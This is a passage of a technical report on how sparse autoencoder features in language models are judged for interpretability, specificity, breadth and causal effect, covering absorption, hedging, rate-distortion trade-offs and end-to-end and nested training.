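# Judging a learned feature: trade-offs among interpretability, specificity, breadth and causal connection

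## What a learned feature is and the four properties asked of it

A learned feature is a direction in a neural network's internal activity. A training procedure finds features by learning to reconstruct that activity from a few such directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, treat features as units of explanation. One feature may be active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, and another on errors in computer code.

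Researchers judge a feature by four properties. A short description should let someone predict when the feature is active (interpretability). The concept in the description should be present when the feature is active (specificity). The feature should be active across the concept's instances (breadth). Changing the feature should change the network's output in the way the description predicts (causal connection). A feature can do well on one of these and badly on the rest.

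### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers called activations. A list of D numbers marks a point in a space of D dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers.

The axes, which in many layers are the individual neurons, seldom have a single clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Other directions often have a clearer meaning. In word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words, subtracting "man" from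 "king" and adding "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this to the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction, and that its activations are the sum of the directions for the concepts present, each multiplied by a strength.

If all these directions had to be at right angles to each other, D dimensions could hold only D concepts. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argued that networks hold many more, because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with D. They called this packing of more concepts than dimensions "superposition". It causes interference, meaning that when one concept is present, the activations also point slightly along the directions of others. Interference does little harm if each concept is rare, because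 rare concepts seldom occur together and a nonlinear step can filter out small errors.

The toy network built by Elhage and colleagues compresses a list of concept strengths f into a shorter list x = Wf, then rebuilds the strengths as f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) explains that the off-diagonal entries of the matrix WᵀW give the interference, or leakage from one concept into another, and that they grow as more concepts share the space. Given five concepts and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important concepts when all five were nearly always present. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to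 real networks.

They also had trouble defining a feature. If a feature is any function of the input, arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car" count. Limiting features to properties that humans understand excludes anything a model has discovered that people have not. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reserves "feature" for a concept the model actually operates on and uses "latent" for a learned direction that may encode one. Much of the literature also calls the learned direction a feature, and this report does the same from here on. It uses "concept" for the thing in the text that the direction may represent.

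### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose activations are sums of a few directions from a very large set. Recovering that set from the activations alone is a problem mathematicians call dictionary learning, and *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes it as inverting the map in the toy model. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small two-layer network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study.

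The notation here follows Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model of that year. The first layer, the encoder, takes an activation vector x and computes how strongly each feature i is active:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a list of learned weights and $b_i$ a learned offset. Because of the ReLU, a feature is either off or active by some positive amount. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activations from the active features:

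$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature i, **b** is a constant vector, and F is the number of features in the dictionary, which is the SAE's width. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\, \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \|\mathbf{d}_i\| \,\right]$$

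The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ means the average over the training activations. The squared distance between x and its rebuilt version is the reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features. Researchers choose λ to set the weight of sparsity relative to reconstruction accuracy. Without the length $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ in the penalty, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match.

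An SAE's L0 is the average number of features active on one token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. All three had an L0 below 300, and their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The total number of features can overstate how many are in use. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

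Later designs mostly change how the SAE becomes sparse. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) give the general loss as the sum of reconstruction error, a sparsity term and an optional term that keeps features from falling out of use. A TopK SAE drops the sparsity term and keeps only the k most active features at each token. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature, below which the feature counts as off. A Matryoshka SAE adds up the losses of nested dictionaries, so the first few thousand features, for example, must rebuild the activations without the others. This pushes common, general concepts into the early positions.

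*Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the encoder as a detector and the decoder as a generator. Researchers read the encoder's output to check whether a concept is present, and they add the decoder's direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The training loss doesn't include concepts, descriptions or any measure of the model's subsequent output, so it doesn't guarantee that a feature is good for either purpose. Bricken and colleagues saw an advantage in leaving the effects on output out of training, because researchers can then use them as an independent check.

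### Interpretability and specificity

Interpretability, as the term is most often used for language models, is how well a short description lets a person or a language model predict when the feature fires. The automated interpretability score measures this by using language models both to write the description and to make the predictions. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing descriptions, instead has a language model write new texts to fit the description and compares them with random texts. Its clarity score is |2p − 1|, where p is the share of pairs in which the written text activates the feature more strongly than the random text does. The score is 0 when p is one half, as expected by chance, and 1 when the feature's activations separate the two kinds of text perfectly.

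*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability for vision models more strictly, as the degree to which features line up with concepts that human annotators have marked. The two definitions differ on a feature that fires on two unrelated topics. Puri and colleagues accept it as long as the description names both, but the feature matches neither topic well when compared with a list of single human concepts. An accurate description therefore doesn't prove that a feature stands for one thing.

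Specificity is the probability that the concept C is present given that the feature is active (A):

$$\text{specificity} = P(C \mid A)$$

Specificity can be measured as precision, the share of the tokens activating a feature that fit its concept. Bricken and colleagues measured it for a feature that responds to Arabic script, which is easy to identify from Unicode characters. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. Precision rose from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% when its activation was above 5. A specificity score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold for counting a feature as active. Puri and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by using a score called purity, which averages precision over every possible threshold.

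Most concepts have no character set to check against, so Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly a thousand activations per feature from 0 (the description is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature scored well, and weak ones scored lower. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes posted online, objects to the feature's name because of these weak activations. It roughly estimates from the published graph that under a tenth of the activations are strong enough to deserve the name, and that the text at the median activation has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had argued that the largest activations matter most because they affect the model's behaviour most. That argument is reasonable for someone who wants to steer the model, but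 it helps less with an alarm that goes off whenever the feature is active, because every weak activation on unrelated text is then a false positive.

### Two readings of breadth, and completeness

Breadth can mean sensitivity or scope. Sensitivity, also called recall, is specificity with the condition turned round:

$$\text{sensitivity} = P(A \mid C)$$

The texts on which a feature fires don't show how many relevant texts it misses. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a feature whose activating texts are all harmful requests. The feature may fire on every harmful request or only on a small, arbitrary subset, and the activating texts look the same either way. The Arabic feature had gaps of this kind. In a random sample, it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature was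 active in exactly those places. One systematic cause of such gaps is feature absorption, in which a general feature doesn't fire where a narrower one has taken over its role.

Measuring sensitivity requires texts that contain the concept, so somebody has to decide what the concept is. If the description is too broad, a perfectly reliable feature appears to miss cases. Tian and colleagues avoid this problem by giving a language model texts that activate the feature, with no description, and asking it for similar texts. Their measure therefore tests only the feature, whereas the result of a measure that starts from a description also depends on that description.

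Scope is how broad a feature's concept is. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and another for transit infrastructure in general, which responded to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. Their code-error feature fired on a misspelt variable in Python, C and Scheme and on division by zero, but not on a typo in English prose, so its concept is broader than errors in one programming language but narrower than mistakes in general. Scope has no standard formula. It is also independent of sensitivity, because a feature that responds to every mention of a single bridge has narrow scope and full sensitivity. Evaluators can confuse the two by choosing the wrong concept. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature would have very low sensitivity if they scored it as a detector of bridges in general.

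Completeness is a property of the whole dictionary: the share of the concepts that matter for which it has any feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. That dictionary would be incomplete even if every borough feature it had were perfectly sensitive. Information about a concept can still be present when the concept has no feature of its own, because several features can specify it together, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would for New York City.

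### What causal connection includes

A feature can track a concept closely and still have no influence on what the model does. A prior question is whether the feature tracks the concept or something that usually comes with it, such as the background in photographs of a certain bird. Klotz and colleagues test this by changing one attribute of an image and checking that the matching features respond. Their test covers what activates a feature, but not its causal connection, which is its effect on the output. Causal connection involves at least five questions that can have different answers.

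Ablation tests a feature's causal importance by setting the feature to zero where it is active and running the rest of the model. How strongly a feature is active is a poor guide to its causal importance. Templeton and colleagues ablated features on the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", which the model should complete with "sad". The two features whose removal mattered most stood for a desire to be alone and for sadness. Leaving aside features that fire at the start of any text, two of the three most active features were shallower, with one responding to "be" in "want to be" and the other to the word "alone".

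Steering sets a feature to a high value, often where it would otherwise be off, to test whether adding it is enough to change the model's behavior. Setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value made Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as the bridge. However, a feature that has a large effect when added may have almost none when ablated, if other features carry the same information.

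Does the effect match the description? *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives features separate input and output scores for this reason, since the texts that activate a feature and the words it makes likelier need not agree. Puri and colleagues compute a score they call faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

The model continues random texts with the feature set to several strengths. $R_0$ is the share of continuations that contain the concept when the feature is at zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any strength. If 10% contain it at zero and 55% at the best strength, faithfulness is 0.45/0.90, or 0.5. The formula uses the result from the best strength, with no penalty if that strength damages the rest of the text.

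One must also check whether the effect is limited to the feature's concept. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic feature, the model predicted Arabic tokens less well, as expected, but predicted a full stop better, because the feature had been lowering the probability of punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. This is a mild side effect in a single-layer model.

The last question is whether the feature has the same effect across contexts. Templeton and colleagues set the code-error feature to a large negative value on a program with a bug, and the model predicted the output that correct code would have given. When they added an extra line prompt at the end of the text, the same intervention made the model rewrite the program without the bug. They noted that this rewriting depended on the details of the prompt.

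### The two meanings of "specificity"

Anthropic's researchers use "specificity" to mean precision, the share of passages a feature fires on that contain the concept, and interpretability papers have followed them. In medical statistics, specificity would be the share of passages without the concept on which the feature does not fire. The two measures can differ considerably when the concept is rare. If 100 of 10,000 passages contain a concept, and a feature fires on 50 passages, 45 of which contain it, the feature's precision is 90%. Its specificity in the medical sense is about 99.95%, because it fires on only 5 of the 9,900 passages without the concept.

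| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Feature silent | 55 | 9,895 | 9,950 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Specificity in the interpretability sense is 45/50, or 90%. Sensitivity is 45/100, or 45%, in both interpretability and medicine. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) defines medical specificity as the share of negative cases that the test correctly calls negative, which here is 9,895/9,900, or 99.95%. Its term for the 90% figure is positive predictive value.

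Medical specificity is misleading here because almost all the passages lack the concept, and a feature gets those right by not firing. A feature that never fires scores 100%. Suppose a less precise feature fires on 500 passages and finds the same 45. Its medical specificity is still 95.4%, although nine in ten of its activations are wrong.

Precision has a weakness of its own, which is that it depends on how common the concept is. Monaghan and colleagues give the relation, where s is sensitivity, t is medical specificity and p is the share of passages with the concept:

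$$P(C \mid A) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-t)(1-p)}$$

With s and t as in the table and p at 1%, this gives the 90% precision. For the same feature, precision falls to about 8% in a collection where one passage in 10,000 contains the concept, and rises to 99.9% in a test set where half the passages do. A reported specificity therefore holds only for text in which the concept is about as common as it was in the test.

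### Which properties might conflict

The most obvious possible conflict is between specificity and sensitivity, since raising the threshold for counting a feature as active removes both false alarms and genuine instances. Sensitivity might also conflict with completeness, because a wider dictionary has room for rarer concepts, but its narrow features may fire on instances that the general features then miss. A feature with wide scope might be less interpretable and less specific if no short description fits everything it responds to, and steering with it might change more of the output than intended. Interpretability might conflict with causal connection, because the features with the clearest activating texts may have little influence on the output, and those with a strong influence may fire on texts that nobody can summarise.

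## Theory: how training sets the properties against one another

Any detector with a firing threshold trades sensitivity against specificity. Feature absorption, the merging of correlated concepts, and a weak causal connection all come from the loss used to train an SAE, so a different loss might avoid them.

### The firing threshold

Raising the threshold above which a feature counts as active can only remove activations. Sensitivity therefore can never rise, and it falls if any of the removed activations were real instances of the concept. Specificity rises when the concept is present less often among the removed activations than among the remaining ones.

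Suppose a concept is present on 25% of the tokens where a feature fires weakly and 98% of those where it fires strongly, as with Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature. The feature fires weakly on 600 tokens and strongly on 400, and it catches every instance of the concept. There are then 150 instances among the weak tokens and 392 among the strong ones, so specificity is 542/1,000, or 54%. A threshold that removes every weak activation raises specificity to 98%, but the feature then catches only 392 of the 542 instances, so its sensitivity drops from 100% to 72%.

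This argument assumes that the concept becomes more likely as the activation grows. If a feature responds most strongly to some other concept, a higher threshold can lower both specificity and breadth. The argument also assumes that activations on instances and non-instances overlap. If they don't, a threshold in the gap gives 100% on both. Superposition makes some overlap likely, because interference from other concepts can activate a feature weakly. A better feature has less overlap, whereas moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. The argument doesn't depend on SAEs and also applies to a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations with labelled examples.

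Training an SAE sets a threshold for each feature, through the offset $b_i$ or the explicit cut-off of a JumpReLU SAE, and sparsity pressure tends to raise it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a matching pattern in features for a word's first letter, using published SAEs of Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B. These features tended to be precise but miss many instances in SAEs with a low L0, and to miss fewer but raise more false alarms in SAEs with a high L0. Because this compares separately trained SAEs rather than one feature at several thresholds, absorption may explain some of the missed instances.

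### Absorption

Absorption lowers sensitivity without increasing specificity. Let **p** and **c** be perpendicular unit vectors. **p** stands for a general concept, such as "starts with S", and **c** for a narrow concept that never occurs without the general one, such as the word "short". A token with both concepts has the activations **p** + **c**.

An SAE with one feature per concept rebuilds this vector exactly, with both features active at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2 before multiplying by the weight λ. A single feature along (**p** + **c**)/√2 also rebuilds the vector exactly, with an activation of √2. Its penalty is about 1.41, so the total loss is lower.

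For this to work, the general feature must not activate on tokens that contain the narrow concept. Encoder weights of **p** − **c** achieve that, since (**p** − **c**)·**p** = 1 and (**p** − **c**)·(**p** + **c**) = 0. If 30% of the tokens that contain the general concept also contain the narrow one, the general feature's sensitivity drops to 70%. Its specificity stays at 100%, because every token that activates it contains the general concept.

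Chanin and colleagues proved a gradual version of this result, which matters because training changes the weights in small steps. In their proof, δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), the general feature's encoder weights are **p** − δ**c**, and the narrow feature's direction is **c** + δ**p**. Reconstruction is exact at every δ. Their penalty counts only the activations, and on tokens with both concepts it falls from 2 to 1. If the penalty also counts the length of each direction, as in the loss that Templeton and colleagues used, it becomes

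$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

This falls from 2 to 1.41 and decreases all the way, so each small step towards absorption lowers the loss.

The exact result requires that the narrow concept never occur alone and that both concepts have constant strength. Chanin and colleagues relaxed these conditions in SAEs with four features, trained on four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, each feature matched one of them. When one concept occurred only alongside another, absorption appeared. When the narrow concept appeared alone 5% of the time, the general feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on tokens with both. When the general concept varied in strength, its feature fired at only 0.22 on a token with both concepts at full strength, and did not fire on one where the general concept was at 0.75. They call this partial absorption. It makes the threshold problem worse,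 because a cut-off meant to remove weak, irrelevant activations also removes these genuine ones.

When a TopK SAE represents two concepts with one feature, it frees a place among the k active features, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in these SAEs too. Ablating the general feature has no effect on tokens where absorption has left it inactive, and steering with the narrow feature also adds the general concept.

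### Splitting in wide dictionaries

The saving from absorption is one case of a general inequality. If features rebuild a vector **x** exactly, with no constant term, the penalty can't be smaller than the length of **x**:

$$\sum_i f_i \|\mathbf{d}_i\| \;\ge\; \Big\|\sum_i f_i \mathbf{d}_i\Big\| = \|\mathbf{x}\|$$

A single feature that points in the same direction as **x** reaches this minimum. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, a dictionary large enough to have one feature for every data point. Reconstruction would be perfect with one active feature per token, but each feature would cover only one example.

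Real dictionaries are far too small for that, but adding features moves them in that direction. Separate features for algebra and geometry may replace a general mathematics feature, which researchers call feature splitting. The new features are narrower in scope but can still be specific and sensitive for their concepts. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l. They didn't think this was necessarily a problem, because both features are easy to identify and a researcher can use them together. Absorption is harder to deal with, because the general feature still appears to be there and its exceptions look arbitrary.

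The extra features that make a wide dictionary more complete can lower the sensitivity of its general features through absorption. If narrow features cover 60% of a general feature's instances and absorb all of them, the general feature's sensitivity is only 40%. Tian and colleagues later found that average sensitivity falls as width increases.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A narrower dictionary has less absorption but more "hedging", in which an SAE with too few features for the concepts in its data mixes correlated concepts into one feature (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025, *Feature Hedging*).

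Suppose an SAE has a single feature for **p** and **c**, where **c** again never occurs without **p**. The clean solution points along **p** and ignores **c**. Now tilt the feature by an angle θ towards **c**, using the same direction for encoder and decoder and no offsets. If **p** occurs alone with probability a and together with **c** with probability b, the average reconstruction error is

$$a\sin^2\theta + b\,(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

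At θ = 0 the error is b and its slope is −2b, so a small tilt always lowers it. The best tilt satisfies tan 2θ = 2b/a. With a = 0.20 and b = 0.05, it is about 13 degrees, which lowers the error from 0.050 to 0.038. The feature's component along **c** is then 0.24 times its component along **p**. When Chanin and colleagues trained a single-feature SAE on data with these probabilities, this ratio was about a quarter.

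The cause is the squared error, which is lower when one feature rebuilds two concepts imperfectly than when it rebuilds one perfectly and omits the other. When **c** never occurs without **p**, a larger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the tilt causes no extra firing. If **c** sometimes occurs without **p**, the tilted feature can fire weakly on those tokens, which lowers specificity. A strong enough penalty can then remove the tilt if the correlation is weak. If **c** occurs mostly where **p** is absent, the feature includes a negative amount of **c** and fires less strongly on tokens that contain both, so a threshold may exclude them. Whichever way the feature tilts, steering with it also changes **c**.

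Nobody knows the full list of concepts in a real model, so Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging indirectly. They added 64 new features to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old features' directions had moved along the new ones, compared with movement along random directions. If an old feature includes a component of a concept that has no feature of its own, it should lose that component once the concept gets one. In SAEs of Gemma-2-2B with between 128 and 65,536 features, the effect was above zero at every width and much larger at widths of 4,096 and below. In a separate case study, they added a single feature, which came to respond to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most along the new feature's direction responded to "rel", the HTML attribute used to link such stylesheets.

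Absorption gets worse as a dictionary grows and hedging gets worse as it shrinks, so no choice of width avoids both. Nested designs have the same trade-off, since the small inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE reduce absorption but increase hedging.

### What single-meaning features cost

Absorption and hedging both lower the loss by mixing concepts. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) treat both as parts of one trade-off. They start from rate-distortion theory, which studies how far one can compress a message for a given loss of accuracy.

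Their rate R is the SAE's L0, and their distortion D is its average reconstruction error. Polysemanticity P measures how far the features are from pointing along single concepts. For m features with directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ and true concept directions $\mathbf{v}_\ell$, it is

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(1-\max_{\ell}\cos^2(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{v}_\ell)\right)$$

A feature that points along one concept contributes 0 to the sum, and one that mixes two perpendicular concepts equally contributes 0.5. The tilted feature in the hedging example contributes about 0.05. Mencattini and colleagues apply the same formula to the encoder weights and add the two results.

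Their main theorem concerns the lowest rate that any SAE can reach within given limits on distortion and polysemanticity:

$$R^*(D_0,P_0)=\inf\{R : D\le D_0,\ P\le P_0\}$$

The theorem is that this rate never falls when the limit on polysemanticity becomes stricter, and neither does the lowest distortion at a fixed rate. The proof is that a stricter limit can only remove SAEs from consideration, and the best of a smaller set can't beat the best of a larger one. This needs no assumption about the data, but it doesn't show that either quantity must rise. Mencattini and colleagues write that tightening monosemanticity, the requirement that each feature have a single meaning, is "never a free lunch". That claim is stronger than their theorem, and they acknowledge that for some data neither quantity rises.

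To calculate the size of the cost, they assume that concepts are at right angles and either present or absent, that the SAE has no offsets, and that each feature is a plain sum of concepts. If each feature stands for a single concept and fires only when that concept is present, then

$$D + R = \text{average number of concepts present}$$

Suppose two concepts always occur together, on half of all tokens, and each concept the SAE omits adds 1 to a token's squared error. An SAE with a separate feature for each concept needs an average of 1 active feature per token to reconstruct both. If it is limited to an average of 0.5, its average squared error is 0.5. A single feature that merges the two concepts leaves no error with an average of 0.5 active features per token. Giving each feature a single meaning therefore makes the SAE either less sparse or less accurate.

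Their second theorem uses this sum to give a minimum for the rate that single-concept features need. The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that no SAE with such features can match the best mixed SAE at the same rate. Whether this assumption holds depends on which concepts occur together. Mencattini and colleagues work this out for three concepts and two features that can both be active. Suppose the best SAE with single-concept features represents concepts j and k and omits i. Replacing the feature for j with a joint feature for i and j lowers the error exactly when j occurs with i more often than without it. The joint feature then misses every instance of j that occurs without i.

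The hedging study attributes the mixing to correlation, whereas Mencattini and colleagues argue that it depends on how often concepts occur together, and they give an example of hedging with zero correlation. Their assumption about offsets may explain part of the disagreement. An offset can represent the average amount of a concept, which leaves less for a feature to pick up. When Chanin and colleagues trained a single-feature SAE with offsets on two independent concepts, the feature matched one concept exactly and the decoder's offset took on the other.

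An experiment with trained TopK SAEs suggests that the trade-off doesn't depend on all of these assumptions. Mencattini and colleagues used 20 artificial concepts in six dimensions, so the concepts' directions couldn't all be at right angles to one another. A stricter limit on any one of rate, distortion or polysemanticity still worsened the best values they could reach on the other two.

They also used the theory to test nine existing metrics on SAEs of Gemma models, reasoning that the metrics should rank SAEs with lower rate and distortion as more polysemantic. For TopK SAEs, the automated interpretability score gave the opposite ranking in 89% of comparisons. This is weaker evidence against the score than it appears, because the theorem describes the best possible SAE within each limit, but the test compares individual trained SAEs, and a poorly trained one can be worse on rate, distortion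 and polysemanticity at once.

### Causal connection and end-to-end training

The reconstruction loss rewards features for explaining variance in the activations, regardless of how later layers use it. If a concept's direction is at right angles to the others, and the concept occurs on a fraction q of tokens with strength s, leaving it out adds qs² to the average error. Omitting a concept with strength 3 therefore adds nine times as much error as omitting an equally common one with strength 1, even if later layers use only the weaker one. Training conflicts with causal connection indirectly, because width and L0 are limited and features that represent unused activity leave fewer for the activity that affects the output. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, similarly warn that sparsity and fidelity don't always accompany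 the properties researchers want.

Braun and colleagues tried to build the effect on output into training. Their end-to-end method replaces one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and runs the rest of the model, whose weights stay fixed. It then compares the resulting next-token probabilities ŷ with the original ones, y:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y},y) + \phi\sum_i f_i$$

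KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The second term is the usual sparsity penalty with weight φ, and all directions have length 1. Reconstruction error no longer appears, so an SAE could produce the right output through computations that the original model doesn't use. To discourage this, a second version adds the error at later layers:

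$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\left\|\hat{\mathbf{a}}^{(k)}-\mathbf{a}^{(k)}\right\|^2$$

Here l is the SAE's layer, L is the number of layers, β is a weight, and $\mathbf{a}^{(k)}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{a}}^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer k without and with the SAE in place.

The tests date from 2024 and used two small models, GPT-2 small from OpenAI and a model with a million parameters trained on simple stories. For one layer of GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs that raised the model's prediction loss by similar amounts:

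| Training loss | L0 | Features in use | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Both end-to-end SAEs needed about half as many active features or fewer. The reconstruction-trained SAE also represented a direction that had little effect on the output, while the version with later layers did not. On samples of about 200 features per SAE, the version with later layers had automated interpretability scores no different from those of reconstruction-trained SAEs at similar L0. At a similar rise in prediction loss, it scored higher in two of the three layers tested.

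The main drawback was that training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. The purely end-to-end version also had much larger errors at later layers, which suggests that the model was computing its output in a different way. Its features changed considerably when training started from a different random seed, so many different dictionaries can produce nearly the same output. Including the error at later layers in the training objective largely fixed both problems.

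End-to-end training addresses only part of causal connection. The KL term measures the effect of the whole reconstruction, so it doesn't test whether changing one feature has the effect its description predicts. The term is also an average over the training text, so important but rare behaviour has little weight. The sparsity penalty remains, so training still favours absorption. Merging **p** and **c** into one feature leaves the activations, and therefore the output, unchanged, but still lowers the penalty from 2 to 1.41.

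## Controlled tests in which the right answer is known

In ordinary text, nobody has a complete list of where a concept is present, so nobody can count a feature's mistakes. Some researchers avoid this problem by choosing concepts with a checkable answer, such as the first letter of a word, the piece on a chess square or the country a city is in. They can then count false alarms and missed instances, and check whether an intervention changes the intended answer and no others.

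### Missed instances in a spelling task

To study absorption, Chanin and colleagues had Gemma-2-2B name the first letter of a word after seeing some solved examples. The word's spelling determines the right answer, but a feature can be faulted for missing a letter only if the model's activations contain information about that letter. The researchers checked this by training probes on 80% of the words and testing them on the rest. For each letter, they then picked the SAE feature whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe.

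They compared features and probes by the F1 score, which is high only if specificity and sensitivity are both high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{specificity} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

No SAE matched the probes. One of the better features, for "starts with S", scored 0.81. That score could result from 100% specificity and 68% sensitivity or from the reverse, so it isn't possible to tell from the score alone which kind of error lowered it.

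This feature fired on most words that begin with S but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. A different feature, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But the "short" feature was about five times as active on this token as the main feature usually was, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

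Ablation showed that the model used this contribution. Chanin and colleagues measured the logit (the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities) of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters. Ablating the "short" feature changed this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. They then removed the probe's direction from the "short" feature and ablated what remained. This had no significant effect, so the part of the feature that represented "starts with S" was responsible for the change. Anyone who relied on the main feature would wrongly conclude that the model had no first-letter information about "short".

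To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main features for that letter were silent. They counted a token as absorbed if the feature with the largest ablation effect pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction and its effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0. Then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens the probe classifies correctly}}$$

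They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs with about 65,000 features had more absorption than SAEs with about 16,000, and SAEs with a lower L0 also had more. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out tokens on which several features share the absorbed role and tokens on which the main feature fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, and ablating features at the word itself has little effect.

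No single L0 was best for all letters. Average F1 scores peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, but the feature for the rare letter Z did best at the lowest L0 available. Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by setting the correct letter's feature to zero and another letter's feature to its usual strength. This worked best in layers 7 to 9, where it changed the answer completely for some words and not at all for others. The narrower SAEs and an L0 between 75 and 150 gave better results, which Chanin and colleagues link to the higher F1 scores of the features involved. But average F1 in layers 7 to 9 peaked at a lower L0, so the best SAE for classifying letters may not be the best one for changing the model's answer.

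### Nested dictionaries

To make absorption costly in training, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the Matryoshka SAE, whose loss adds up the errors of nested dictionaries, each consisting of the first m features:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

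The last term, with weight α, keeps features from falling out of use. In the main experiment, $\mathcal{M}$ contained five sizes: 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

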